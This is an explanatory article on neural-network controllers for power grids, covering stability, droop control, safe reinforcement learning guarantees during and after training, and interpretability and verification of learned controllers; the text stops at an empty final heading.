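# Deep neural network controllers: why their behaviour during learning is hard to guarantee, and what this means for power grids

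## Neural-network controllers and how a power grid is kept stable

A neural-network controller is a control rule for a physical system that uses a neural network in place of an engineer's formula. Researchers have proposed such controllers for robots, vehicles and electric power grids. A network can represent a much wider range of responses than a formula with one or two constants, and a training algorithm can adjust it to do well on a particular system. But its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which change with every training step, and an engineer cannot tell from them what the network will do. A common argument is that nobody can guarantee anything about such a controller until its training has converged, meaning that further steps no longer change it materially, and that it therefore should not be used on a power grid. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2022)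 write in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control* that the lack of explicit stability and safety guarantees has hindered deployment on real grids.

### Controllers, closed loops and gains

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a physical system into actions on it. Machine-learning researchers usually call this a "policy", which *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (Recht, 2018) defines as a function that takes the past states and actions of a system and returns the next action. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) uses an old mechanical example, the centrifugal governor of a steam engine. The engine's shaft spins a pair of weights. When the engine speeds up, the weights fly apart and a linkage closes the throttle, so the engine slows and the weights fall back.

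The governor and the engine act on each other in a cycle that engineers call a closed loop. If the governor acted on the engine without receiving any measurement back, the system would be open loop.

Stanford's lecture slides *Feedback control systems* show the difference between open-loop and closed-loop control with a heated plate. The open-loop heater computes its power by assuming that the room is at 70°F and that each watt warms the plate by one degree. For a target of 150°F, it supplies 80 watts. If the room is really at 65°F, the plate ends up five degrees too cold and nothing corrects it. The closed-loop version adds a temperature sensor and subtracts k·(error) from the heater power, where the error is the measured temperature minus the target. The constant k, called the gain, sets how strongly the controller responds to a given error. With a gain of 4 watts per degree, the five-degree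 shortfall shrinks to one degree.

A higher gain would shrink it further, but that arithmetic covers only the temperature at which the plate settles, not whether it settles at all. Åström and Murray warn that feedback can itself cause oscillation or runaway behaviour. They add that cause-and-effect reasoning about closed loops is often misleading, so engineers need formal methods. A system is stable if it returns to its acceptable range after a disturbance, which rules out such behaviour. Stability is a property of the whole closed loop, so the same governor can hold one engine steady and make another surge.

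### What a grid controller has to hold

The frequency of an alternating-current grid (nominally 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America) follows the speed of its large spinning generators. When customers draw more power than the plants supply, the difference comes out of the rotors' motion, and the frequency falls. Cui (2024), in *Structured Control and Learning for Sustainable Power Systems*, a doctoral dissertation, models each node of the grid with the standard "swing equation":

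M · (rate of change of ω) = p − D·ω − u(ω) − (power flowing out to neighbouring nodes)

Here ω is the deviation from the nominal frequency, M the inertia of the rotors, p the net power fed in at the node, D the damping that generators and loads already provide, and u(ω) the controller's action. Wind turbines, solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, electronic converters that add little or no inertia by themselves. As these sources replace conventional plants, M gets smaller and the same power shortfall changes the frequency faster. But an inverter can follow almost any response curve within its power limits, which a steam turbine cannot. This flexibility is much of the reason for the interest in learned controllers.

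Engineers judge a frequency disturbance by how fast the frequency changes at first, how low it falls, and where it settles. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, note that the lowest point determines whether the grid automatically cuts off some customers to keep supplying the rest, which is called load shedding. These frequency changes take seconds, but emergency actions after a fault often have to come within tens of milliseconds.

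Voltage is more local, since it differs from node to node. Operators express it as a fraction of its nominal value ("per unit"), and in the distribution networks that Su and colleagues describe, a violation means a voltage below 0.95 or above 1.05. Strong sun at noon can raise the voltage above the upper limit on a street with many rooftop solar panels, and heavy demand after sunset can drop it below the lower one. The usual remedy is to adjust reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that moves back and forth between source and load in each cycle without doing net work. Injecting reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Inverters can make this adjustment thousands of times a second.

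A third task is to relieve overloaded lines. Power spreads over all available paths according to their electrical properties, so an operator cannot choose which line it takes. But opening or closing a switch changes the set of paths and can move flow off the overloaded line. The limit on a line is mostly heat, which builds up over minutes. Su and colleagues list overload relief among the applications of learned preventive control, which acts while the grid is still in normal operation. A switch is either open or closed, so the idea of a gain does not apply here, and most of the mathematics of stability below concerns frequency and voltage.

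On 28 April 2025, a grid failure blacked out Spain and Portugal. The expert panel's final report, published by the European association of transmission operators ENTSO-E (2026), attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, and generators that disconnected or cut their output quickly. None of these involves a learned controller. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 megawatts and Portugal 5,900, the entire load of both countries, in a cascade of about 90 seconds. Restoration took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

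The cascade was a self-reinforcing feedback loop. When a plant disconnects because the voltage is too high, it stops absorbing any reactive power it was absorbing, so the voltage nearby rises further and the next plant disconnects. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* describes how these disconnections left the peninsula short of power, the frequency fell, and the Iberian system finally lost its link with the rest of the continent. Ninety seconds is very little time for control-room operators to react, so the control rules already built into the equipment have to work largely without human help.

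### Droop control and a grid with one node

In most equipment that rule is droop control, in which the device responds in proportion to the deviation. For frequency, Cui writes it as u = k·ω, capped at the device's limits. The rule comes from the mechanics of conventional generators, and engineers program inverters to imitate it. Some versions add a dead band, a range of small deviations to which the device does not respond. For voltage, the corresponding rule sets reactive power along a curve that falls as the voltage rises, and the IEEE 1547 standard for connecting small generators includes it. Droop control is simple, but Feng and colleagues point out that it can destabilise a network if the gains are badly chosen.

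The smallest case that shows how is a grid with a single controlled node. In the model that Feng and colleagues use, the voltage at the node is

v = X·q + v_env

where q is the reactive power that the inverter injects, X says how strongly the voltage responds to it, and v_env collects everything the inverter cannot influence, such as load and sunshine. (Their v is the squared voltage, a detail that the example can ignore.) Let e be the deviation of v from its nominal value. Every ΔT seconds the controller measures e and changes q by −ΔT·k·e. It adjusts q step by step because a rule that sets q outright from the present voltage cannot bring the voltage back into range after every disturbance. Such a rule would leave a remainder, like the last degree missing from the heated plate.

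Putting the adjustment into the voltage equation gives the closed loop:

new e = e − X·ΔT·k·e = (1 − X·ΔT·k)·e

So each step multiplies the deviation by the same number. Take X = 0.5 and ΔT = 1, which makes the multiplier 1 − 0.5k, and start with the voltage 4 per cent too high:

| Gain k | Multiplier | Deviation at the start and after one, two and three steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.04, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 | settles smoothly |
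| 2 | 0 | 0.04, 0, 0, 0 | gone in one step |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.04, −0.02, 0.01, −0.005 | overshoots, then settles |
| 4 | −1 | 0.04, −0.04, 0.04, −0.04 | swings for ever |
| 5 | −1.5 | 0.04, −0.06, 0.09, −0.135 | grows without limit |

In the bottom row, the initial deviation of 0.04 is within the permitted band of ±0.05, so the node needed no correction. The controller with k = 5 always pushes the voltage in the right direction, but so strongly that its first action takes the voltage out of the band on the other side, and each later action increases the deviation.

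The deviation decays to zero exactly when the multiplier is between −1 and 1, that is, when the gain k is between 0 and 2/(X·ΔT), which is 4 in this example. The deviation stays constant if k = 0 and grows if k is negative. Feng and colleagues prove a condition for whole networks of nodes that reduces to this range when there is only one node.

The range of usable gains depends on the loop as well as the controller. An inverter that acts every millisecond, with ΔT = 0.001, could use any gain up to 4,000. If a change elsewhere in the grid doubled X to 1 in the original example, the upper limit would drop to 2, and a gain of 3, which worked before, would double the deviation at every step. This matters because operators often do not know the exact electrical parameters of a distribution network.

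Still, an engineer who knows X and ΔT, or safe bounds on them, only has to check whether this controller's k lies in the range. If it does, the engineer knows, without simulations or tests, that the voltage will return to nominal after a disturbance of any size. If k is later changed, the engineer can quickly repeat the check.

### A neural network in place of the gain

In droop control, the graph of action against deviation is a straight line with slope k. With the kind of neural network that Cui trains for frequency control, the line has bends, and each straight piece has its own slope and so its own gain. Each of the network's 20 units adds a constant to the measured deviation and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network then multiplies these outputs by further constants and adds them up to give the action. All of these constants are the network's weights.

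Even a tiny network of this type can damp small disturbances but amplify large ones, which no single gain can do. Suppose that one unit gives the one-node controller a slope of 1 for small deviations and a second unit, active only beyond 0.03, raises the slope to 5, with a mirror image for negative deviations. A disturbance of 0.10 leads to −0.09, then 0.075, and dies away. A disturbance of 0.15 leads to −0.165, then 0.1875, and grows. The threshold between the two outcomes is 0.12, which is not one of the network's weights, although an engineer can still calculate it by hand when there are only two units. Feng and colleagues simulate disturbances of 5 to 15 per cent of nominal voltage, so this controller would have passed tests at the mild end of that range.

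The extra freedom improves performance. Cui found that networks restricted to a stable shape had an average cost about 11 per cent lower than the best straight-line droop on a simulated 39-node version of the New England grid.

Nobody sets the weights by hand. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm improves a controller by trial and error. In the voltage study by Feng and colleagues it goes roughly like this:

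1. The controller measures the voltage and acts.
2. The algorithm records the new voltage and a cost, which grows with the square of any excursion beyond the limits and with the size of the action.
3. From a batch of such records it estimates, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the total future cost.
4. It shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the cost, and the cycle starts again.

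Training accounts for stability only indirectly, because unstable behaviour tends to raise the training loss. This is a weak safeguard. Cui also trained a network of unrestricted shape on the New England grid. Its loss fell and levelled off like that of the restricted network, but the controller produced large, unstable oscillations when it ran the simulated grid. In the dissertation, Cui attributes this to the fact that training checks only a finite number of trajectories.

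In both studies the trial and error took place in a simulator. According to the review by Su and colleagues, this is the norm for power grids, and training on real equipment is rare and mostly limited to low-risk cases such as managing energy in buildings. Simulation is much faster. Cui's training run used 600 rounds of 800 simulated disturbances, each two seconds long, which a computer completed in 18 minutes. A real grid would have needed eleven days of uninterrupted disturbances. Simulation also allows training under conditions that no operator would deliberately create on a real grid. Feng and colleagues, for example, begin every training episode with a voltage violation at all nodes.

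Engineers can train a controller in a simulator, freeze its weights and then install it. A fixed network then runs the grid, and the earlier versions produced during training never affect real customers. But Su and colleagues warn that the controller may take unsafe actions on the real grid if the simulator's model of it is wrong. Grids also change after the controller is installed, as X did above.

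Online learning continues to update the controller while it runs the real system. This would let the controller adapt to such changes, but it also removes the protection that the simulator gave. Feng and colleagues note that a controller can become unstable during simulated training and halt the run, which wastes some computing time. In online learning, every intermediate set of weights controls the actual voltage until the next update.

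## What a guarantee about a learning controller states

Whether a guarantee covers those intermediate controllers depends on its wording, and the word "safe" alone is not specific enough to tell. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several notions of safety that researchers use and calls it a common mistake to treat them as one concept. A full guarantee specifies what property is guaranteed, how firmly, under what assumptions about the system, and for which of the controllers produced in training.

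### The property and the assumptions

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) lists three kinds of safety requirement: limits on the state of the system (such as a voltage), limits on the controller's actions, and stability. A controller can meet one of these and fail another. On the one-node grid, the endless swing of ±0.04 at a gain of 4 stays within the permitted band of ±0.05, yet the loop is not stable. A gain of 1 gives a stable loop, but a sudden disturbance of 0.08 still puts the voltage outside the band until the controller's first action halves the deviation. No controller that acts only after measuring can prevent this, so a guarantee about limits has to state the largest disturbance it covers. A guarantee can also concern performance, such as how quickly the controller removes a deviation. Gains of 1, 2 and 3 are all stable, but a gain of 2 is the fastest.

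Brunke and colleagues write that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure in the problem's formulation. For the one-node grid, these are the voltage equation and the values of X and ΔT. If X later changes, a guarantee worked out for X = 0.5 no longer applies to the operator's grid, though it is still true of a grid with X = 0.5.

Stronger assumptions generally allow stronger guarantees. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) compares methods by what they assume and what they guarantee. Some need the system's equations, or a simulator that reproduces it exactly. Others learn a model from recorded data, and their guarantees tend to hold only with some probability. Methods that make very few assumptions work on a wider range of machines but usually have no theoretical guarantee.

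The limits can also go out of date. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that most methods fix the limits at design time and assume they stay valid after deployment. For example, a fixed limit on the current in a power line may be too high on a hot, still day and too low on a cold, windy one.

### Always, probably or on average

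Let c be the amount by which some quantity exceeds its limit, so that c ≤ 0 means the limit holds. For the one-node voltage, c = |e| − 0.05. Brunke and colleagues define three levels of strength:

- A hard constraint requires c ≤ 0 at every step.
- A probabilistic constraint requires c ≤ 0 with at least a stated probability p.
- A soft constraint only encourages c ≤ 0, for instance through a penalty in the training cost, or limits the expected total of c over a run.

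A safety probability means little unless the period it covers is stated. A controller that acts once a second, or 86,400 times a day, and keeps the voltage within its limits with probability 0.9999 at each step will break a limit about nine times a day on average. If the violations were independent, fewer than one day in 5,000 would pass without one. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter form, which requires the whole trajectory to stay within the safe set with probability at least 1 − δ.

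A limit on an expected total can imply a limit on the probability of any violation. If the total is the number of steps outside the safe set, every run with a violation adds at least one, so an expected total of at most 0.01 means that the probability of any violation is also at most 0.01. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) uses a version of this result with discounted costs. The converse does not hold, because a controller with a 1 per cent chance of spending 50 steps outside the safe set has an expected total of 0.5.

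Grids have both hard and soft constraints. Su and colleagues class equipment limits, storage capacities, the power balance at each node and some voltage and stability limits as hard. Electric-car owners' satisfaction with their charging is a soft constraint. Operators may also let certain lines and voltages exceed their limits briefly, and a cumulative limit can suit those cases. But most grid constraints must hold at every instant. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) gives voltage limits in power systems as an example where hard constraints are appropriate, because a single violation can be catastrophic.

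A limit on the average would not protect such an operator from a short, large violation. One voltage controller that Su and colleagues describe is designed to keep the total excess beyond ±0.05, added up over all nodes, low. Suppose an operator permits an average excess of 0.0001 per one-second step at a single node, which adds up to 8.64 over a day. The controller could use nearly all of this by holding the voltage at 1.15, which is 0.10 above the limit, for 86 seconds, and still satisfy the constraint. The cascade that blacked out Spain and Portugal took about 90 seconds. If the constraint averages over many days, the controller could concentrate the excess permitted for 100 days in one of them, and good behaviour on the other 99 would not reconnect the plants that dropped out.

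Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) similarly judge that constraints on expected values are typically insufficient for most engineering systems. Their paper, *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, deals mainly with chemical plants.

### After convergence or at every update

Training produces a sequence of controllers, π₁, π₂, …, πₙ, one for each set of weights. Zhao and colleagues call a controller feasible if every transition it can cause, from a state s through an action a to the next state s′, satisfies

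Cᵢ(s, a, s′) ≤ wᵢ for every constraint i

where Cᵢ is the cost that measures the constraint and wᵢ its limit. "State-wise safety after convergence" requires only the final controller πₙ to be feasible. "State-wise safety during training" requires every controller in the sequence to be feasible. The same distinction applies to other properties such as stability, so the general terms here are an after-convergence guarantee and an every-update guarantee. An every-update guarantee includes the after-convergence one, since πₙ is part of the sequence.

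A guarantee that applies only after convergence allows the controller to visit unsafe states during training and learn from them. Zhao and colleagues describe two ways to guarantee safety at every update. In the first, the engineer defines a set of safe controllers in advance, which takes a lot of prior knowledge, and projects any controller that leaves the set back into it. In the second, training starts with one controller known to be safe and adds others to the set only when the data confirm that they are safe too. Both methods restrict exploration, which can lower the final controller's reward.

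If training takes place in an accurate simulator and only the final controller goes into service, a guarantee that holds after convergence is enough for the real grid. A controller that learns online, while operating the grid, needs a guarantee that holds at every update.

Bloor and colleagues classify safety requirements along two dimensions, the type of safety (statistical or hard) and the phase (training or deployment). For the one-node grid, the combinations look like this:

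| | Final controller | Every controller during training |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | The installed gain keeps the average excess voltage below a set amount | Each gain that training tries does so |
| Hard | The installed gain never takes the voltage out of its band, for disturbances up to a stated size | No gain that training tries ever does so |

Process plants, they write, typically need hard safety in both phases, while standard constrained reinforcement learning mainly offers statistical safety for the converged controller.

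A guarantee that covers every update can still be weak over many updates. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) presents an algorithm that returns a safe controller whenever someone stops it, where "safe" means that the expected total cost is within its limit. The algorithm estimates that cost from trial episodes, so with enough episodes, each update keeps a safe controller safe with a probability that the user chooses. If that probability were 99 per cent and the errors were independent, 100 updates would have only a 37 per cent chance of all producing safe controllers.

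### What converges when training converges

People usually judge convergence from the reward curve, a plot of average reward per episode against training time. A flat curve shows that the average has stopped improving, but a rare violation barely changes that average. Cui's unrestricted network was unstable even though its loss levelled off. Controllers produced while the curve is flat can also differ considerably from one another. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) found in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* that popular algorithms for continuous control pass through regions where a single update can lead to a wide range of total rewards.

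*Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that the training loss of large networks stabilises while the weights fail to reach a point where the gradient is zero. Weights can also move without changing the controller's action. If two units switch on at the same deviation, for example, slopes of 2 and 3 produce the same total action as slopes of 1 and 4.

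Only the actions reach the grid, so the most useful sense of convergence is that updates no longer materially change the action for any measurement. This still does not make the controller safe. An algorithm that stops for good at a gain of 5 has converged completely, and the voltage deviation grows by half at every step. Nor does safety require convergence. If training alternated for ever between gains of 1 and 3, each would halve the deviation and the voltage would settle. (In larger systems, switching between controllers that are each stable can itself cause instability, so a guarantee for online learning has to cover the switching too.)

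Some proofs establish convergence only on average. The primal-dual method, a common way to train under constraints, penalises violations. The penalty rises while the controller breaks the limit and falls while it stays within it. A high penalty pushes the controller back within the limit, the penalty then falls, and the controller drifts towards violations again, so training can oscillate around the best solution indefinitely. The convergence result applies to a mixture, meaning a controller drawn at random from all those in the run, and the latest controller may keep swinging between safe and unsafe.

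*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) shows how the usual bounds can hide unsafe episodes. These bounds add up violations over all training episodes and count an episode that stays below the limit as a negative violation. If one episode exceeds the limit by three units and the next stays three units below it, the sum is zero, so an algorithm could have a total violation of zero and still be unsafe in every second episode. Müller and colleagues count only the positive violations. For systems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that a modified primal-dual algorithm makes this total grow more slowly than the number of episodes. Violations are then small in most episodes, but individual episodes can still be unsafe, so an operator with hard limits could not let even this algorithm learn on a live grid.

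### Reaching the best controller through an unstable one

The one-node grid is simple enough to follow a whole training run by hand. Take X = 0.5 and ΔT = 1 as before, and let training minimise

J(k) = (1 − 0.5k)²

which is the square of the multiplier. Gradient descent moves k against the slope of J. The slope is −(1 − 0.5k), so the update is

new k = k + s·(1 − 0.5k)

where s is the step size. Start from the stable gain k = 1, and use a step size of 8 for the first update and 2 for the second:

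| | Gain k | Multiplier | J | A deviation of 0.04 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| After the first update (s = 8) | 5 | −1.5 | 2.25 | −0.06 |
| After the second update (s = 2) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At k = 2 the slope is zero, so the cost, the weight and the actions have all converged, and the controller is the best possible one. This run would satisfy a guarantee of stability after convergence, but not a guarantee of stability at every update. In online learning, the gain of 5 would drive the real voltage out of its band at once. If the next update came only after five actions, the size of the deviation would by then be 0.30.

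A smaller step would have prevented this. J is below 1 exactly when the loop is stable, so a run that starts stable and lowers J at every update stays stable. Any constant step size below 4 achieves that. But this works because J happens to be the square of the multiplier.

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee*, explain more generally when descent preserves stability. In a classical linear control problem, the cost adds up squared deviations and actions over all future time, so it goes to infinity as the controller approaches the edge of the stable range. Every controller whose cost is no higher than the current one's therefore lies at least a fixed distance inside the edge, and descent with a small enough constant step size cannot cross it. On the one-node grid, the sum of squared deviations after an initial deviation of 1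 is 4/(k·(4 − k)), which becomes infinite at k = 4. Small steps from k = 1 lead safely to k = 2, but a step size of 8 would jump to about k = 8.1, outside the stable range.

If the engineer also limits how strongly the loop may amplify disturbances, the barrier can disappear. Zhang, Hu and Başar show that the cost can remain finite at the edge of this limit, so an update may lower the cost and still break the limit. They prove, for linear controllers, that two of the three algorithms they study nevertheless stay within the limit at every update.

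### Violations after the reward had converged

In the worked example, the unsafe controller appeared before convergence, but *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* (Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff, 2022) found violations that persisted afterwards. The researchers simulated a household with a solar panel, two batteries and a grid connection. Every minute, a neural network with two layers of 32 units set how much power the batteries and the connection should supply or absorb to keep costs low. Demand and solar output came from real measurements, with 100 days used for training and another 20 for evaluation.

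The safety requirement, called an islanding constraint, was that the batteries always hold enough energy to run the household for an hour if the grid connection failed. The researchers calculated the necessary reserve by working backwards from the end of that hour. For each minute, they used pessimistic forecasts of demand and sunshine to find which charge levels would allow the batteries to stay within their range for the rest of the hour.

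Two controllers were trained with the same learning algorithm. One had a safety layer that replaced any action that would break a constraint with the closest permitted action. The other, the baseline, had a layer that enforced the power balance, the power limits and the batteries' charge range, but it treated islanding as a soft constraint, so the controller only received a penalty proportional to the shortfall.

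The fully protected controller respected the islanding constraint throughout training. The average shortfall fell as the agents learned to avoid the penalty, but the baseline was still breaking the constraint after its reward had converged. The researchers then ran 50 simulated days, and also tested the protected controller with its islanding safeguard removed:

| Controller | Largest shortfall (kWh) | Mean cost per day | Mean penalty per day |
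|---|---|---|---|
| Full safety layer | 0.00000006 | 122.69 | 120.96 |
| Islanding safeguard removed after training | 0.40 | 121.39 | 128.16 |
| Baseline | 0.67 | 114.34 | 156.10 |

Eichelbeck and colleagues attribute the tiny shortfall in the first row to the numerical tolerance of their solver. The second row shows that a controller that was safe throughout training can become unsafe once the layer that kept it safe is removed.

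The baseline's daily cost was about 7 per cent lower than the protected controller's, but its penalties were higher. Training gave cost and penalty equal weight, and their sum was about 270 for the baseline and 244 for the protected controller. The baseline's lower cost therefore did not make up for its higher penalties, and its training had produced a controller that was unsafe and also scored worse on the training objective.

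The largest shortfall was about 5 per cent of the two batteries' combined capacity, and it would have mattered only if the connection had failed at that time. The protected controller's guarantee also depends on a model that leaves out line losses and reactive power, and on forecast errors staying within known bounds.

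## Why an unreadable network makes such a guarantee hard to give

The guarantees for the one-node grid came from reading the controller. An engineer only has to check that k lies in the stable range to know that the voltage will settle. A deep network has thousands of weights instead of k, and nobody knows how to get a comparable guarantee by inspecting them. Logemann and Veith, in *Analyzing Exact Output Regions of Reinforcement Learning Policy Neural Networks*, infer that nobody can yet guarantee how such controllers will behave, and that they are unacceptable in critical infrastructure. Whether this follows depends on what counts as reading a controller and whether there is another way to get a guarantee.

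### Four senses of "interpretable"

Researchers call a model interpretable if people can understand it, but they mean different things by this, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes the concept as ill-defined. The usual distinctions come from Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*:

- Simulatability: a person can take the inputs and the parameters and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time.
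- Decomposability: every input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that a person can state.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training algorithm, for instance well enough to prove that it will converge to a unique solution on data it has not yet met.
- Post-hoc interpretability: someone produces an account of the model's decisions after training. The account can be useful without describing how the model works.

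A droop controller is simulatable, since its action is one multiplication, and decomposable, since k is the strength of the response. The two-unit network from the one-node example is also both, since one unit sets the response to small deviations and the other adds to it beyond 0.03. Networks soon lose both properties as they grow. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a network with two layers of 256 units to choose among 219 switching actions. It has at least 256 × 256 + 256 × 219 = 121,600 weights, not counting those on its inputs. At one multiplication per second, a person would need about 34 hours to work out a single action, and the controller acts every five minutes.

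Lipton warns against assuming that a model has these properties because of its type. A deep decision tree or a very long list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Even simulatability is not enough for a guarantee. Working through the calculation for one measurement gives the action for that measurement. With droop control, this also determines the action for every other measurement, because the response is a straight line, but with a network it does not. Judging whether an action is too strong also requires knowing X and ΔT, which are properties of the grid.

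Of Lipton's senses of transparency, algorithmic transparency is the closest to the question of convergence. Lipton suggests that a convergence proof may give some confidence in a linear model that is continually retrained on new data, and notes that deep learning has no such proof. But the training run on the one-node grid converged under an algorithm simple enough to follow by hand, and it still produced an unstable controller along the way.

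### Opacity, complexity, randomness and secrecy

A network is opaque in the sense that there is no known way to read its behaviour off its weights. A system can be complex without being opaque. For example, a simulator of a national grid contains a huge number of equations, but each describes a particular line, generator or load. Even a network with many units need not be opaque if it has only one input, because an engineer can plot its action against that input and see the whole controller. But if the inputs are ten voltages, a plot with ten values for each would need ten billion points.

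Opacity is also different from randomness. A fixed network that always takes its highest-ranked action responds the same way to the same measurement every time, even though people cannot foresee the response. If a droop controller instead picks a gain of 1 or 3 at random at every step, its exact behaviour is unpredictable, but both gains halve the deviation, so an engineer can guarantee that the voltage will settle.

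In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) uses "black box" both for functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and for proprietary ones. A manufacturer that keeps k secret can make its controller understandable by publishing k, but a deep network remains too complicated to understand even after its weights are published.

### The argument in four premises

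Set out in full, the argument against learning controllers runs as follows:

1. An operator may let a controller run a critical system only if someone can state beforehand how it will behave in all permitted conditions.
2. Trials cover only finitely many conditions.
3. For a conventional controller, the parameters supply the rest, but nobody can read it off the weights of a deep network.
4. Every update changes the weights, so whatever anyone found out about the earlier network lapses.

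Therefore nobody can guarantee anything about a deep network controller before its training has converged.

Logemann and Veith defend the first premise by arguing that operators cannot take responsibility for a control system that nobody can validate. The two-unit network shows why trials are not enough, because it could pass a thousand tests at 0.10 and still diverge above 0.12.

The conclusion does not fit the premises well. Only the claim that findings lapse concerns training, and findings stop lapsing when the updates stop, whether or not training has converged. Engineers can freeze a half-trained network and study it for as long as they like. Convergence also does not make the weights readable. If the first three premises are true and there is no other source of knowledge, they rule out converged networks too, so waiting for convergence would not help.

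The argument also assumes that trials and reading the parameters are the only ways to learn what a controller will do. Most ways out of it attack this assumption or one of the premises:

| Way out | Claim it denies |
|---|---|
| Accept a statistical guarantee | The operator needs a statement about all conditions (premise 1) |
| Check every state of a system that has finitely many | Trials always leave some conditions untested (premise 2) |
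| Explain the network, or replace it with a readable rule | The controller's behaviour is unreadable (premise 3) |
| Prove a property of a fixed network by computation | Someone has to read the weights (premise 3) |
| Design the network so that any weights give a stable loop | Someone has to read the weights, and an update cancels what is known (premises 3 and 4) |
| Put a safety filter between the network and the grid | The guarantee has to come from the network's weights (premises 3 and 4) |

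Checking every state works in small artificial tasks. Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, trained a network to drive a simulated taxi that must deliver passengers before its fuel runs out. Their program obtained the network's action in every state that the taxi could reach under the network's control, which came to only 206 states. A model checker, software that calculates exactly whether a system has a stated property, then confirmed that the taxi would finish two jobs with probability 1. The states of a power grid can't be listed this way because voltages vary continuously.

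A network can be designed for stability even when the system is not small. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (2020) requires only that the controller's action rise with the frequency deviation and be zero when the deviation is zero. For the grid model in that paper, this ensures stability over a large set of states. Rudin counts this kind of restriction as a light form of interpretability, so one could say that the engineer understands this one property of the network and can ignore the rest. In *Explainability, interpretability, & safety in ML for electric power systems*, Donti describes a related method whose guarantee holds even before training, when the network is randomly initialised.

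### Is proof enough without understanding?

Grid researchers disagree about this, sometimes without noticing. Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, call explainability a critical requirement for deployment, because operators will not accept decisions they cannot understand. Bui, Das and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Techniques in Smart Grid Applications*, also list the lack of explainability among the main obstacles. But the first remedy they propose under that heading is formal verification, which proves that a controller has a certain property without explaining how the controller works.

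The argument for proof is that it covers all permitted conditions, as the first premise requires. Lipton observes that if trust only means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model earns it and interpretability serves no purpose. Lipton also points out that humans have none of the listed forms of transparency, and grids have always relied on human operators.

Understanding a network matters because a proof covers only the property that someone thought to write down. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as low-risk. This was correct on the data, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, but it would have been dangerous if doctors had used the model to decide whom to treat. A proof of the model's accuracy on such data would not have exposed the mistake. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising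 Neural Modules* (2025) reports a similar case, in which a change that made a network easier to read revealed a flaw in how it played the video game Pong. The researchers retrained the network without the opponent's position as an input, and it performed only slightly worse.

Marzari and colleagues add that engineers have to write safety properties by hand, which may be infeasible for complex tasks. Donti lists three questions about a model for the grid: whether people can be confident in deploying it, what it prioritises or misses, and how to diagnose what went wrong. A proof mainly addresses the first question, but investigators of a blackout need an answer to the third.

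Proof is therefore enough for a guarantee in the sense used so far. Understanding the network helps in choosing what to prove and in finding faults afterwards. If someone could understand the network in enough detail, that would also provide a guarantee, and several groups have tried to do this for grid controllers.

### Feature attribution

Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the responsibility for a decision. The best-known method, SHAP, takes the difference between the controller's output and its average output and divides it among the inputs. It computes an input's share by comparing the output with and without that input and averaging the difference over combinations of the other inputs. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) applies SHAP to a controller for industrial compressed air. It presents the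 average importance of each input, plots of how an input's share varies with its value, and breakdowns of single decisions. Engineers can use the plots to check whether the controller's responses are physically plausible.

*Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy in Distribution Network Control*, by Dobravec and Žabkar, reports that other researchers have applied SHAP to a neural network that sheds load on the grid when the voltage is too low. SHAP can reveal that a controller depends on a measurement it should ignore.

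SHAP does not show whether the loop is stable. On the one-node grid the deviation is the only input, so SHAP attributes the whole action to it. With an average of zero, a deviation of 0.04 gets an attribution of −0.12 at a gain of 3 and −0.20 at a gain of 5. Both attributions have the right sign and identify the right measurement. But a correction larger than 0.16 makes this deviation grow, as happens at a gain of 5, and that limit depends on X and ΔT, which SHAP does not use.

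It is also unclear how much such explanations help people in general. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested five explanation methods by asking people to predict a model's outputs. Only two methods clearly improved people's predictions, each in one kind of test. One was LIME, which fits a simple model around a single input, and the other was based on typical examples. People's ratings of an explanation did not indicate whether it helped them predict the outputs.

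### Typical days as explanations

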